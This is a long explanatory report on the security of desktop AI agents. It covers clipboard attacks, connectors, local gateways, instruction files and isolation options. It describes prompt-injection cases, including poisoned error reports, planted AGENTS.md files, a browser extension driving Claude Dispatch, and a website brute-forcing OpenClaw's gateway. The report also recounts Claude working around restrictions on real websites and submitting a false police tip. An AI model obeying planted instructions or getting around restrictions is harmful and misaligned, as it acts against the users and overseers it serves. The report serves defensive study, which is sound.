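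Windows Terminal already warns users about pasting commands, and Apple added a warning to the Mac's Terminal app in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the Mac warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, chat agent or e-mail app. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway".

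This warning suits the people ClickFix usually targets but works poorly for agents. *Introducing Clipboard Protection*, a post by the Mac security company Phorion, reports that the warning appears only if the user is not a developer and has not opened Terminal in the last 30 days. Many people who run agents are developers, so they would not see it. Where the warning does appear, an agent may click "Paste Anyway" to continue its task unless the harness stops and asks the user.

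### Defences that work without a person

macOS 26.4 also has a second check, which applies to developers too. It looks for web addresses in text pasted from a browser and blocks the paste if an address is on a list of known dangerous sites. It should work equally well when an agent does the pasting, but it will miss a site that is not yet on the list.

*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) examines how this check works. Before a paste goes through, macOS sends its malware scanner a message containing the text, the name of the program it came from, and the name of the program about to receive it. The scanner can then allow or block the paste. The message gives much better provenance than an ordinary Mac program gets from the clipboard, but Apple reserves it for its own software, so other security tools have to monitor the clipboard and keyboard less directly.

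On Windows, Microsoft Defender instead now scans the clipboard for malicious commands copied from the web and clears them before anyone can paste them. This protects the Run dialog and other places as well as Terminal. In November 2026, Microsoft said it was still rolling out the clearing step and expected to finish by the end of the year. Browser makers can act even earlier. Opera added its own protection against ClickFix in July 2026, as Dent (2026) reported in *Opera's new security feature stops copy paste attacks from malicious websites*.

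Phorion sells organisations a tool that can ask the user about a suspicious paste and blocks the paste if nobody answers. Blocking is a sensible default when an agent is working alone, but the agent must not be able to answer the question itself.

All these checks look for dangerous commands, so they miss a false payment reference, which looks like a harmless string of characters. They also apply only to the clipboard and do nothing if an agent reads a command on a web page and types it.

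An agent with its own session has a separate clipboard, which protects the user's copied passwords and would keep a planted link from reaching the user. However, remote desktop and virtual machine software often shares the clipboard between the two environments, and clipboard synchronisation may also connect them if both use the same cloud account. Even with sharing turned off, programs inside the agent's session can replace a copied payment reference before the agent pastes it.

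## Channels between programs: local services, browser extensions, connectors and shared folders

An inter-process channel is any way for one running program to pass data or commands to another. Many desktop agents read the screen and also take instructions through these channels. A phone app may send the agent a task, a browser extension may send it a web page, and a calendar program may return the data it requests without anyone opening a window.

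Channels between programs can be safer than clicking. A request to create an event at 3 p.m. does not depend on where a button is, and a program can allow that request without allowing anything else. But the receiving program must still identify the sender. Access to these channels adds the most to what web pages and browser extensions can do, because the browser restricts both. An agent that carries out their requests can take actions for them that the browser would block.

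### How the receiver identifies the sender

A program can offer a service to other software by listening on a local network port, a numbered address that other computers normally cannot reach. Any program on the computer can connect, and the connection does not identify the caller. A web page can often connect too, because the browser displaying it runs on the same computer. For WebSockets, a common kind of two-way connection, the browser reports which website is connecting, but the service has to check that report. Many services also require a password or a secret token.

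On Linux and macOS, a program can instead use a Unix socket, which web pages cannot open. File permissions control which accounts can connect, and the system can report the caller's account and process number. Windows has a similar mechanism called a named pipe. Many services check only the account, so they accept connections from any program the user runs.

Links can also start an app. For example, a video-calling app can register its own type of link so that clicking one in an e-mail opens a meeting. The browser usually asks the user before opening the app. The app generally receives the link's text with no reliable record of who wrote it, so an agent that accepts tasks through links should show the user the task and wait for approval.

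Browsers let an extension exchange messages with a desktop program through native messaging. A file on the computer lists the extensions that may do this, and the browser tells the program which one is calling. The program can therefore tell fairly reliably which extension sent a message, but not what prompted the extension to send it. An agent's own extension can also be a target. In *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, Udinmwen (2026) reported a way to push Claude's Chrome extension into tasks involving Gmail and calendars.

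Application scripting lets one program control another through commands, such as a command to send an email. Since 2018, macOS has asked the user before letting one app script another, and it remembers the answer for that pair of apps. However, when an agent runs a script from Terminal, macOS usually treats Terminal as the sender, so the user's approval also covers other scripts that run there. On Windows, a program can generally script Excel and similar applications without the user being asked, as long as both run at the same integrity level. Linux desktops send many such commands over D-Bus, which can identify the calling process, but many services accept requests from any program in the session.

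### Connectors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for giving models tools and data. A connector, which the standard calls an MCP server, makes a program or online service available to an agent. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The agent's app asks the connector what tools it offers.
2. The connector returns a list of names, descriptions and required inputs, which the app adds to the model's context.
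3. The model chooses a tool, such as one that lists calendar events, and supplies a date.
4. The app passes the request to the connector and gives the result to the model.

The agent's app usually starts a local connector and exchanges text with it directly. The connector treats whatever program started it as acting for the user. The app sends the connector its name, but the protocol provides no way to verify it. An online connector usually requires the user to sign in, which identifies an account but not the program using it.

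When a connector returns a result, the app can identify the connector but not who wrote the text in the result. Researchers at Tenet exploited this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. They submitted false reports containing instructions, which coding agents read through a genuine connector. TNW's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry set-up exposed them to false reports, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Checking the connector's identity would not have stopped the attack, because Sentry delivered the reports as it should.

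### Files that agents treat as instructions

Coding agents, which write software and run commands, look for instruction files in the folder where they start. A file called AGENTS.md, for example, might contain instructions on how to test a project or which programming style to use. The agent recognises the file by its name and location. The operating system records which account owns the file, but files written by a browser or software library running under the user's account also belong to the user, so ownership doesn't show whether the user wrote the instructions.

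Researchers at NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could write its own AGENTS.md file and make OpenAI's Codex agent add unwanted code without telling the user. OpenAI replied that the risk was not much greater than with any compromised library, according to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. That is fair for a library that already runs code on the computer, but less so when AGENTS.md comes from a website that can only save a text file.

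Manifold Security found that project settings can cause an agent's tools to run a program. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* quotes the firm's warning that these settings can arrive in a zip file, on a shared drive or through a synchronised folder. Colleagues often exchange work in these ways, so a file from a familiar sender may still be unsafe.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can hand programming jobs to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Cowork can also change files in the job's folder, Claude Code ignores the instructions and settings stored there, because an earlier Cowork task could have altered them. This protects against planted files without requiring the model to recognise them, but Claude Code also loses any legitimate instructions in the folder.

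### Claude Dispatch

Dispatch lets a person send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an app through which Claude can work with local files, run commands and operate other programs. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (March 2026) presented Dispatch as a way to assign computer-use tasks while away from the desk.

Gal Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November 2026 that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website did not show a link to Dispatch, but a browser extension with permission to run scripts on the site could still send it instructions, which Dispatch treated as the user's. The boundary between the browser and the desktop failed because Dispatch accepted a signed-in account as evidence that the instructions came from the user.

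In the test, Claude Desktop installed a package that opened the Calculator app. Claude hesitated at first, but a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user led it to continue. The requests for approval appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them too. According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch denies a request if nobody answers within ten minutes. This protects an absent user only if other software cannot approve the request first.

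Weizman's company, Forever Security, sells security software for computers that run agents, so it benefits from concern about this kind of attack. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives a more cautious account. The researchers reported no real-world attacks and ran the test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. They described but did not demonstrate an attack from one computer to another, such as from a home computer to a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account. They also said two other Claude features had the same weakness but published no tests of either.

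The researchers say they told Anthropic about the flaw on 14 May. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. On 13 October, it told them it planned to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. The researchers say the flaw was still exploitable in early November. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says Dispatch is closed to new users but existing users can keep using it for now. It also advises them to trust every app and service in the chain between phone and desktop. A user following that advice could easily overlook a browser extension, because it is not an obvious part of the chain.

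### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack that the company found on a customer's computer. An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering notes, contained instructions for Codex to install a package that security researchers had already identified as malicious. Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

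Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a website could have saved it without a click, but did not show that this happened. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking, though they displayed a download notification, while Brave asked the user first.

An agent can end up obeying instructions in a file that a stranger supplied. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and that it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. That trust then extends to a file that someone else adds later. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they do not do this for plain text.

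Forever Security tested both Codex and Claude Code:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| File | The one from the customer's computer | One that the researchers wrote |
| Effect | Ran the attacker's code | Sent the user's login token to the researchers |
| Success rate | More than 90% | About 50% |

The two rates are not a direct comparison of the agents, because the tests used different files and goals. Most of the Codex trials used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The attack on Codex also changed settings for the whole computer, so it could affect later work in other folders.

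Forever Security says that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are organisations, so this does not mean that half of all users do so. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that the disclosure is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked the company's figures. However, independent evidence shows that criminals use project files to attack developers. Google Cloud describes a malicious code-editor settings file, verified by an analyst at its security firm Mandiant, that was packaged as part of a coding challenge.

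Vendors could change how agents treat instruction files, even though Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to follow these files. Before obeying an instruction file, an agent could check for the label that Windows and macOS put on browser downloads. This would catch a file that a website saves to Downloads, but not one from a shared drive or a compromised library. The agent could also ask the user to approve the text the first time, and again whenever it changes.

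### OpenClaw's local gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its central component is a gateway, a local service that passes instructions to the agent and to any connected phones or computers. The gateway requires a password or token, and by default it accepts connections only from the same computer.

In February 2026, researchers at Oasis Security found that a website could get through these protections. OpenClaw's own advisory appears in the GitHub Advisory Database as *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026). It identifies three failures:

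- For some types of client, the gateway did not check which website was calling.
- It did not limit wrong password attempts from the same computer.
- It could approve a new device from the same computer without asking the user.

The designers treated a connection from the same computer as a sign that it came from the user's own tools. But a web page open in the user's browser could also connect from that computer, and if it guessed the password, it gained an operator's control of the agent.

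Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) says that any website could silently take over a developer's agent and compares the result to a full compromise of the computer. The advisory is more measured and calls the problem "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the user opened a malicious page and the gateway used a password that the page could guess. A long random token would have been very hard to guess. The advisory rates the severity "high" on one version of the standard scale and "medium" on a newer one. Oasis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for managing agents' access, although the product it promotes here is not endpoint security.

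OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours. Version 2026.2.25 checks the calling website more consistently, limits password attempts from browsers and no longer silently approves new devices from them. These changes fix the disclosed flaw without requiring the model to detect an attack.

Other advisories show that such checks are difficult to apply everywhere. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes a crafted link that could make OpenClaw's control page send its access key to an attacker. The page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address. OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) records that a separate local service that worked with OpenClaw's browser extension required no credential. In March, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) described another failure to check the calling website,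 which occurred when OpenClaw relied on a separate server to sign users in.

These fixes did not change OpenClaw's general approach. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (July 2026) says that signed-in operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval step. A malicious plugin could therefore still do considerable harm.

### How much the three cases have in common

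In all three cases, a sender with few privileges could direct an agent with many. One might conclude that the software checked the account or the computer when it should have checked the particular caller. The evidence supports this to different degrees:

| Case | Sender | What the software accepted | What would have been better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Dispatch | Browser extension | A signed-in account | A key held on the user's phone |
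| Downloads folder | Unknown, possibly a website | A file in a trusted folder | The user's approval of the file's text |
| OpenClaw | Website | A local connection and a guessed password | The website's address, plus approval of new devices |

Dispatch fits best, because the account was genuine but the user had not sent the instruction. Dispatch could have accepted instructions only from a phone that the user had paired with the computer, and shown approval requests on the phone or in the desktop app, where a browser extension could not have answered them. Checking the website's address would not have solved the problem, because the extension worked inside the genuine claude.ai page.

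OpenClaw also fits this pattern, although its gateway required a password and so did not rely only on the connection being local. The password protected the gateway much less than it should have, because the gateway relaxed its other checks for local connections.

The Downloads case fits the pattern only loosely, because no program called the agent and no one signed in. The agent found a file and obeyed it because of its location, without knowing where it came from. The attack also depended on persuading the model. Markovic reports that Codex refuses a short request to install a package but complies when the request is in a long, ordinary-looking document. The Dispatch attack also required some persuasion, but OpenClaw's gateway gave attackers control before the model had to make any decision.

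This difference affects what better identity checks can achieve. They can keep a website out of OpenClaw's gateway altogether. They can also show that an instruction file came from the web, but Codex may still need to read downloaded files to do its job. For example, an agent that sorts the Downloads folder has to read text written by strangers without following instructions in it.

### The Windows registry of connectors

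Microsoft has tried to make connectors easier to see and control. Its Windows On-Device Registry lists connectors that agents can use, including ones built into Windows, other local ones and online services. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which Windows asks the user for permission before an agent runs these connectors. Each agent has a settings page where the user can later see and change which connectors it can use.

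Messages between agents and registered connectors go through a Windows component called the MCP proxy. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) says that the proxy verifies which client is calling, enforces permissions and logs each interaction. This improves on a local port, which any program can call without identifying itself. If a calendar connector deletes an event, the log should help an administrator identify which agent requested the deletion.

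Windows also requires a connector's developer to declare its tools in advance, and the list must match the tools the connector provides when it runs, according to Microsoft. A connector that registers as a calendar reader should therefore not be able to later add a tool for sending mail without Windows detecting it. By default, Windows runs registered connectors in a contained agent workspace.

The user's consent is less precise than the list of tools. Microsoft explains that permission to read the user's files belongs to the agent's app, not to each connector. If a user grants file access for a document connector, a weather connector that the app uses in the same session gets access too. This recreates the ambient authority problem on a smaller scale.

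Some connectors remain outside these protections. Windows normally excludes connectors without a package identity, which it uses to tell which installed app a connector belongs to. Users can admit them by turning on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting. The setting is meant for testing, but a user who needs a particular connector may leave it on. An agent's app can also start a connector directly, without using the registry.

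Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the checks work. Origin notes that Microsoft has published little about how Windows validates clients, manages consent or enforces access. When Origin examined the registry's software, it found a database of the user's consent decisions, along with detailed records of calls between agents and connectors.

The registry would probably not have prevented any of the three attacks, because none of them went through the MCP proxy. Dispatch received its instructions through Anthropic's own service, Codex read a file from a folder, and OpenClaw listened on its own local port. The registry would not reliably stop Tenet's false error reports either, because the proxy can confirm that an approved agent called the Sentry connector without detecting that a stranger wrote the report.

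## Separate accounts, sessions and virtual machines for agents

An agent that runs in the user's account and on their desktop is exposed to the weaknesses of every interface described so far. Isolation reduces what the agent shares with the user. A developer can restrict the agent's process, give the agent its own account and session, run it in a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer), or move it to a remote machine.

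Suppose a user asks an agent to read a folder of invoices, enter the totals in a spreadsheet and e-mail the spreadsheet to an accountant. While it works, the agent typically shares the following with the user:

| Option | Screen and input | Clipboard | Files | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Shared, unless the policy blocks them | Shared, unless the policy blocks it | Those the policy allows | Runs as the user, but can read saved logins only if the policy allows it |
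| Separate account and session | Separate | Separate | Folders the user shares, and any open to every account | None, until someone signs in |
| Virtual machine on the device | Separate, but usually visible in a window on the user's desktop | Often shared for convenience | Folders the user connects | None, until someone signs in |
| Remote machine | Separate, but a person may be able to watch or take over | Depends on the remote desktop settings | None on the user's computer | The agent's own, and any the user enters |

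The options run roughly from weakest to strongest. The first two share a kernel with the user's programs, so a serious flaw in the kernel could defeat either. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a remote machine has its own hardware as well.

### Restricting the process

A restricted process runs under the user's account without some of the account's permissions. Windows can do this with an AppContainer, and Linux and macOS have similar mechanisms. In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that gives developers a single way to use all of these mechanisms. The developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that a piece of code needs, and MXC enforces it with the chosen form of isolation.

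*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces how this works in the published code. On Windows, MXC creates the program in a suspended state and lets it run only once the restrictions are in place. It also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables instead of its parent's, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The policy can stop the program from using the clipboard, switching desktops or generating input.

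These restrictions suit a script that adds up invoices, but an agent that cannot generate input cannot operate a spreadsheet program. Relaxing the policy does not solve this on Windows, because an AppContainer runs at Low integrity and User Interface Privilege Isolation stops it from clicking in ordinary programs. On an X11 desktop, however, a restricted program with access to the display can click anywhere. It could open a file manager outside the sandbox and read files through it that its own policy forbids.

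Process isolation is therefore more useful for the code an agent writes than for the harness that clicks. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run inside containers. Simular, which makes computer-use agents, uses MXC similarly to keep its agent's shell commands from writing outside an allowed folder.

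Someone also has to write the policy. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, describes an audit mode that records what a trusted tool uses and turns the record into a policy. The sandbox is off during recording, so the mode is unsafe for unchecked code. It works best for a tool that does much the same thing every time. An agent that handles both invoices and holiday bookings would need either a separate policy for each task or one broad enough for both.

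### The Windows agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft announced the agent workspace, an experimental feature that gives an agent its own account and session on the user's PC. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through applications. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

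The agent has its own desktop, so it can work in one program while the user types in another. Because Windows separates sessions, a malicious program on the user's desktop cannot simply click "Allow" in the agent's window, as it could if both ran in the same session. The agent also cannot easily take a screenshot of a private message on the user's screen. Microsoft says this arrangement is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine.

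The agent's account is a standard one without administrator rights. Windows can give it read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on made all six available. Later preview builds ask for consent by default, and each agent has a settings page with three options:

- **Allow always:** The agent can use the folders whenever it needs to.
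- **Ask every time:** Windows asks the user whenever the agent needs access.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses the agent's requests.

Each option covers all six folders. A user who wants the agent to read invoices in Documents therefore also lets it change family photographs in Pictures. This falls short of Microsoft's principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", although Microsoft promised finer controls before a general release. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) mentions a narrower method, sharing files with the agent's account as one would with another person's account on the same PC. The user could put the invoices in a separate folder and share only that folder.

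The agent needs no consent to open folders that Windows makes available to every signed-in account, such as the public user folders, or applications installed for all users. A household that uses a public folder to exchange documents may not realise that an agent can read them. To keep an agent away from an application, an administrator has to install it only for particular users.

Because Downloads is shared, an agent in its own workspace can still read a file of instructions that a website saves there, which is the problem described in the previous section. The agent can also write to the shared folders, so if misled, it could leave instructions in Documents that a coding agent in the user's account later follows. The separate account stops the agent from changing the user's settings directly, but the shared folders still let it influence the user's other programs indirectly.

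Connectors from the Windows registry normally run in the agent's session too. Microsoft explains that a contained connector cannot directly reach the user's credentials, settings or open windows, but it can run programs in its own session and use the internet, so it could send out any files the user lets it read.

### Session isolation in MXC

MXC offers session isolation as a stronger alternative to restricting a process. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that separating the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices mitigates interface spoofing, input injection and leaks between sessions. The claim is reasonable for attacks that cross from one session to another, because a program in the agent's session cannot cover the user's bank window with a fake one or type into it.

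Separating the agent does not prevent attacks within its own session, where programs can still interfere with each other and a web page can still draw a fake system warning.

A session goes through these steps, according to Holmwood:

1. Windows creates a new account for the agent.
2. MXC asks Windows to share the folders listed in the policy with that account.
3. Windows starts the session and runs the program as the agent's account.
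4. MXC passes the program's input and output between the two sessions.
5. Windows ends the session and removes the account.

By default, the new account cannot read the user's profile, personal settings or encrypted secrets. Sharing a folder also shares everything inside it, so MXC has a filter meant to drop requests for whole drives and major system folders. In June, Microsoft had not documented exactly what else the agent's account could do, because that depended on a Windows component it had not yet released.

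The first release supported only non-interactive sessions, in which programs run in the background without a desktop that a person or an agent can operate. Such a session could run the script that adds up the invoices, but not an agent that clicks through a spreadsheet. Microsoft said it planned to add more capabilities in later releases. The older, experimental agent workspace was the most useful feature for computer use because it already had a desktop.

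### What Microsoft undertakes to defend

When Microsoft introduced the agent workspace in 2025, it said the workspace was "built on recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend". But the MXC code it published in June 2026 came with a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the policies MXC generated allowed too much.

These statements cover different products, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The workspace relies on the separation between accounts and between sessions, and Microsoft lists both as security boundaries. MXC's session isolation relies on them too, but MXC also has to turn a developer's policy into the right restrictions. If MXC shares too many folders, the agent can read private files without breaching either boundary.

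Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that the team had removed the warning from the repository the day before, that no form of isolation changed at that point, and that the virtual machine options remained experimental. It still recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

Removing a warning also doesn't commit Microsoft to fixing every way around the product, and the company last revised its list of security boundaries before it launched MXC. A flaw that let an agent's account read another user's private files would probably still qualify for a security update, but a policy that was too permissive might not.

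Policies for managing MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering company computers, were also unfinished in October. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that they would arrive "soon". Until then, a company would have to rely more on each agent's developer to choose suitable restrictions.

Developers who don't use Windows have other choices. InfoQ (2026) concluded in June that no single security model for agents dominated. It described several established container and virtual machine systems, and a Linux project called Guardian Shell. Guardian Shell uses the kernel to enforce a separate policy for each agent, without changes to the agent's code. MXC also runs on Linux and macOS, but its protection depends on what each system can enforce. On macOS, for example, it could not restrict a program to particular websites as of October.

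### A virtual machine on the same computer

A virtual machine runs its own copy of an operating system. A program that takes complete control of that copy still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the real computer. So even an agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine doesn't automatically have access to the user's files outside it.

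A virtual machine protects the user from the agent well, but it does little to protect the agent if the user's computer is already infected. The virtual machine's screen usually appears in a window on the user's desktop, where a hostile program may be able to capture the window or click in it.

Convenience features can also weaken the separation. A shared clipboard may let the agent read a password that the user copied for another purpose. A folder shared as read-only is safer than one the agent can change, although the agent can still read its contents.

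One of MXC's experimental options uses Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine available in some editions of Windows. In the version Holmwood examined, MXC gave the sandbox read-only access to folders containing its helper program and a copy of Python, and write access to one folder containing the start-up script and logs. Network access was on, so a program in the sandbox could still send files placed there over the internet.

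Starting a full copy of Windows takes time and memory, so Microsoft is also working on micro-VMs, which contain only what a particular piece of code needs. It recommends them for sensitive data or untrusted code, citing research showing that AI models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. MXC's documentation gives a start-up time of about 0.1 seconds and memory use of about 100 megabytes for one micro-VM, according to the personal notes. Micro-VMs suit code that runs without a desktop, so a computer-use agent would still need a larger virtual machine.

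In July 2026, security researchers reported weaknesses in sandboxes that AI agents use, so it would be unwise to assume that a separate account, session or virtual machine isolates an agent perfectly.

### A remote machine

Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June 2026, runs an agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres. It is designed for computer-use agents that process screenshots and act step by step, and these agents can also run code and local connectors (Microsoft, 2026). An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection may therefore be able to operate the Cloud PC's interface, run code and use the connectors, but the Cloud PC does not hold the user's files.

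A company keeps a pool of these machines, and Microsoft describes how an agent uses one:

1. **Prepare:** An administrator chooses the software, region and size for the pool.
2. **Acquire:** The service reserves a Cloud PC after checking that the agent may use that pool.
3. **Connect:** The agent signs in with its own account, using credentials tied to the device.
4. **Act:** The agent works while security software monitors the machine, and a person can watch.
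5. **Release:** The service destroys the credentials, resets the Cloud PC and returns it to the pool.

The reset is an advantage over a long-lived account on the user's PC. If a web page misleads the agent into saving a malicious settings file, that file should not affect the next task. Microsoft says the service also removes a machine from the pool if it fails a health check during the session. But the reset applies only to the Cloud PC, so if the agent saved the file in the company's shared storage, it would still be there after the reset.

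Giving the agent its own account also lets a company set the agent's permissions separately from the employee's. For the invoice task, an administrator could give the agent access to the invoice folder and the accounting program but not the personnel records, even if the employee who assigned the task can open all three.

However, some websites will not recognise the agent's account. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* explains that a person can then take control of the Cloud PC, enter a password and hand control back. This keeps the password from the model, but the Cloud PC stays logged in to the website and the agent can use it. Malware that records keystrokes on the user's computer may also capture the password before it reaches the Cloud PC.

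### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork uses two levels of isolation. Holmwood notes that it runs code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with limits on programs' requests to the kernel and a list of permitted network destinations. But computer use happens outside that virtual machine, on the user's real desktop. Anthropic's documentation makes this distinction clear, though a user who has heard that Cowork runs in a virtual machine could easily miss it.

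In the invoice example, Cowork might write a short program to extract the totals and run it in the virtual machine. If a bug in the program deleted files, it could damage only the folders the user had shared. To finish the job, Cowork might open the user's spreadsheet and mail programs. It would then be using the same screen, input system and logins as the user, and the virtual machine would not limit its clicks.

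The model also connects the two parts. Suppose one of the invoices contains hidden text with an instruction to forward the user's recent e-mails. The program runs safely in the virtual machine and returns the text to the model in its output. If the model follows the instruction, it can forward the e-mails by clicking in the mail program on the real desktop, where the virtual machine offers no protection.

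Cowork's computer use runs on the real desktop because people want it to use applications they have already installed and accounts they have already logged in to, and most of those are there. Moving computer use into the virtual machine would be safer, but the user would have to reinstall the applications and log in again to each account the agent needed. The safest approach within Cowork's current design is probably to do as much as possible with code and shared folders, and to use computer use only for programs the agent can't operate any other way.

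### Containment without an attacker

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

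In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to press reports.

These cases came from evaluations and from Anthropic's own work, so they do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But they show that a developer cannot rely only on filters for malicious text, because there is none to find when the model itself decides that getting around an obstacle is the best way to finish a task.

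Running Claude in a virtual machine, or even on a remote computer, would not by itself have stopped it from submitting a form on a public website, because the harm was outside the machine and Claude needed only an ordinary internet connection to cause it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That would be too strict for most office work, but a list of permitted websites would have a similar effect for an agent that needs only a few.

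Microsoft starts from a similar assumption, that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing whether or not someone has misled it. It argues that a control is unreliable if the agent can inspect or influence it, because the agent may bypass it. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October 2026 announcement of MXC's general release, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works. If it also changes those settings to finish faster, it could break the site while trying to help.

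A policy that makes the settings read-only would prevent this whether the agent was acting on a prompt injection, a mistake or an overconfident plan. This works only if the agent cannot edit the policy or get another program to change the settings.

### What isolation cannot do

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do, but it does not make the agent's information more reliable. If an agent in a virtual machine enters the wrong bank details from a false invoice and the user pays the bill, the money goes to the wrong person even though the isolation worked as intended.

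An agent also becomes useful largely through the exceptions that people make for it. In the invoice task, each one gives a successful prompt injection something more to work with:

| What the agent needs to do | What the user grants | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Read access to a folder | The agent could reveal the contents to someone else, if it has network access |
| Save the spreadsheet | Write access to the folder | The agent could alter or delete the invoices |
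| Check a supplier's details | Access to the web | A page could mislead the agent |
| Send the result | The user's mail login | The agent could read old messages or write to anyone as the user |

The combination of permissions matters more than any single one. An agent that can read private invoices cannot leak them over the internet if it has no way to send data out, and one that browses the web without access to private data has little to leak. When the same agent can read the invoices and browse the web, a stranger's web page can influence a program that has both the invoices and a way to send them.

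The user can keep these grants small and still let the agent do the task. If the agent works from a copy of the invoices, it can't delete the originals. If it has a separate output folder, it doesn't need write access to the invoice folder. The agent could send the spreadsheet from its own mailbox, which would keep the user's old messages out of reach, or leave it in the output folder for the user to check and send. If the accountant's address never changes, the mail system could let the agent's mailbox send only to that address.

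Tasks that depend on the user's identity are harder to divide up. An agent that pays invoices needs access to a bank account, and many banks offer customers only a full login. Running the browser on a Cloud PC would protect the files on the user's laptop, but the agent could still make any payment that login allows. The bank would have to set a narrower limit, for example by offering a second login that can prepare payments but not approve them.

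## What endpoint security tools can see and enforce

Endpoint security is the tools and policies an organisation uses to monitor and control individual computers. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, while endpoint security should show what the agent did with its access and stop the agent if necessary. Most of these tools look for malicious programs, but a misled agent is usually a legitimate program operating other legitimate programs.

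### What the tools record

Antivirus software checks files and running programs for harmful code. An endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool also keeps a record of activity that analysts can search later. It typically covers:

- which programs started, what started them and with what command
- which files programs created or changed
- which network addresses they connected to
- sign-ins and changes to system settings

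On a Mac, much of this comes from Endpoint Security, an Apple interface for security software. Since macOS 15.4, released in March 2025, it has also reported changes to privacy permissions, according to Tsai. A tool can therefore record that an agent gained permission to control other apps.

These records suit agents that run commands better than agents that click. Suppose an employee asks an agent to e-mail a report to a client, but text on a web page persuades it to send the report to a stranger. If the agent sends the file by running a command, the record may show the harness starting a program, with the destination written in the command. If the agent clicks through the mail program, the record looks more like this:

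| What the agent does | What an EDR tool might record |
|---|---|
| Reads the page with the planted text | The browser connected to a website |
| Sends a screenshot to the model | The harness connected to the model's vendor |
| Attaches the report | The mail program opened a file |
| Clicks "Send" | The mail program connected to the company's mail server |

Each entry shows a trusted program doing something ordinary. No entry links the harness to the mail program, because a click doesn't start a new process. The entries also don't include the planted text.

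An EDR tool could also record the clicks and key presses that the harness generates. It would then collect passwords and private messages, and analysts still wouldn't learn why the harness clicked.

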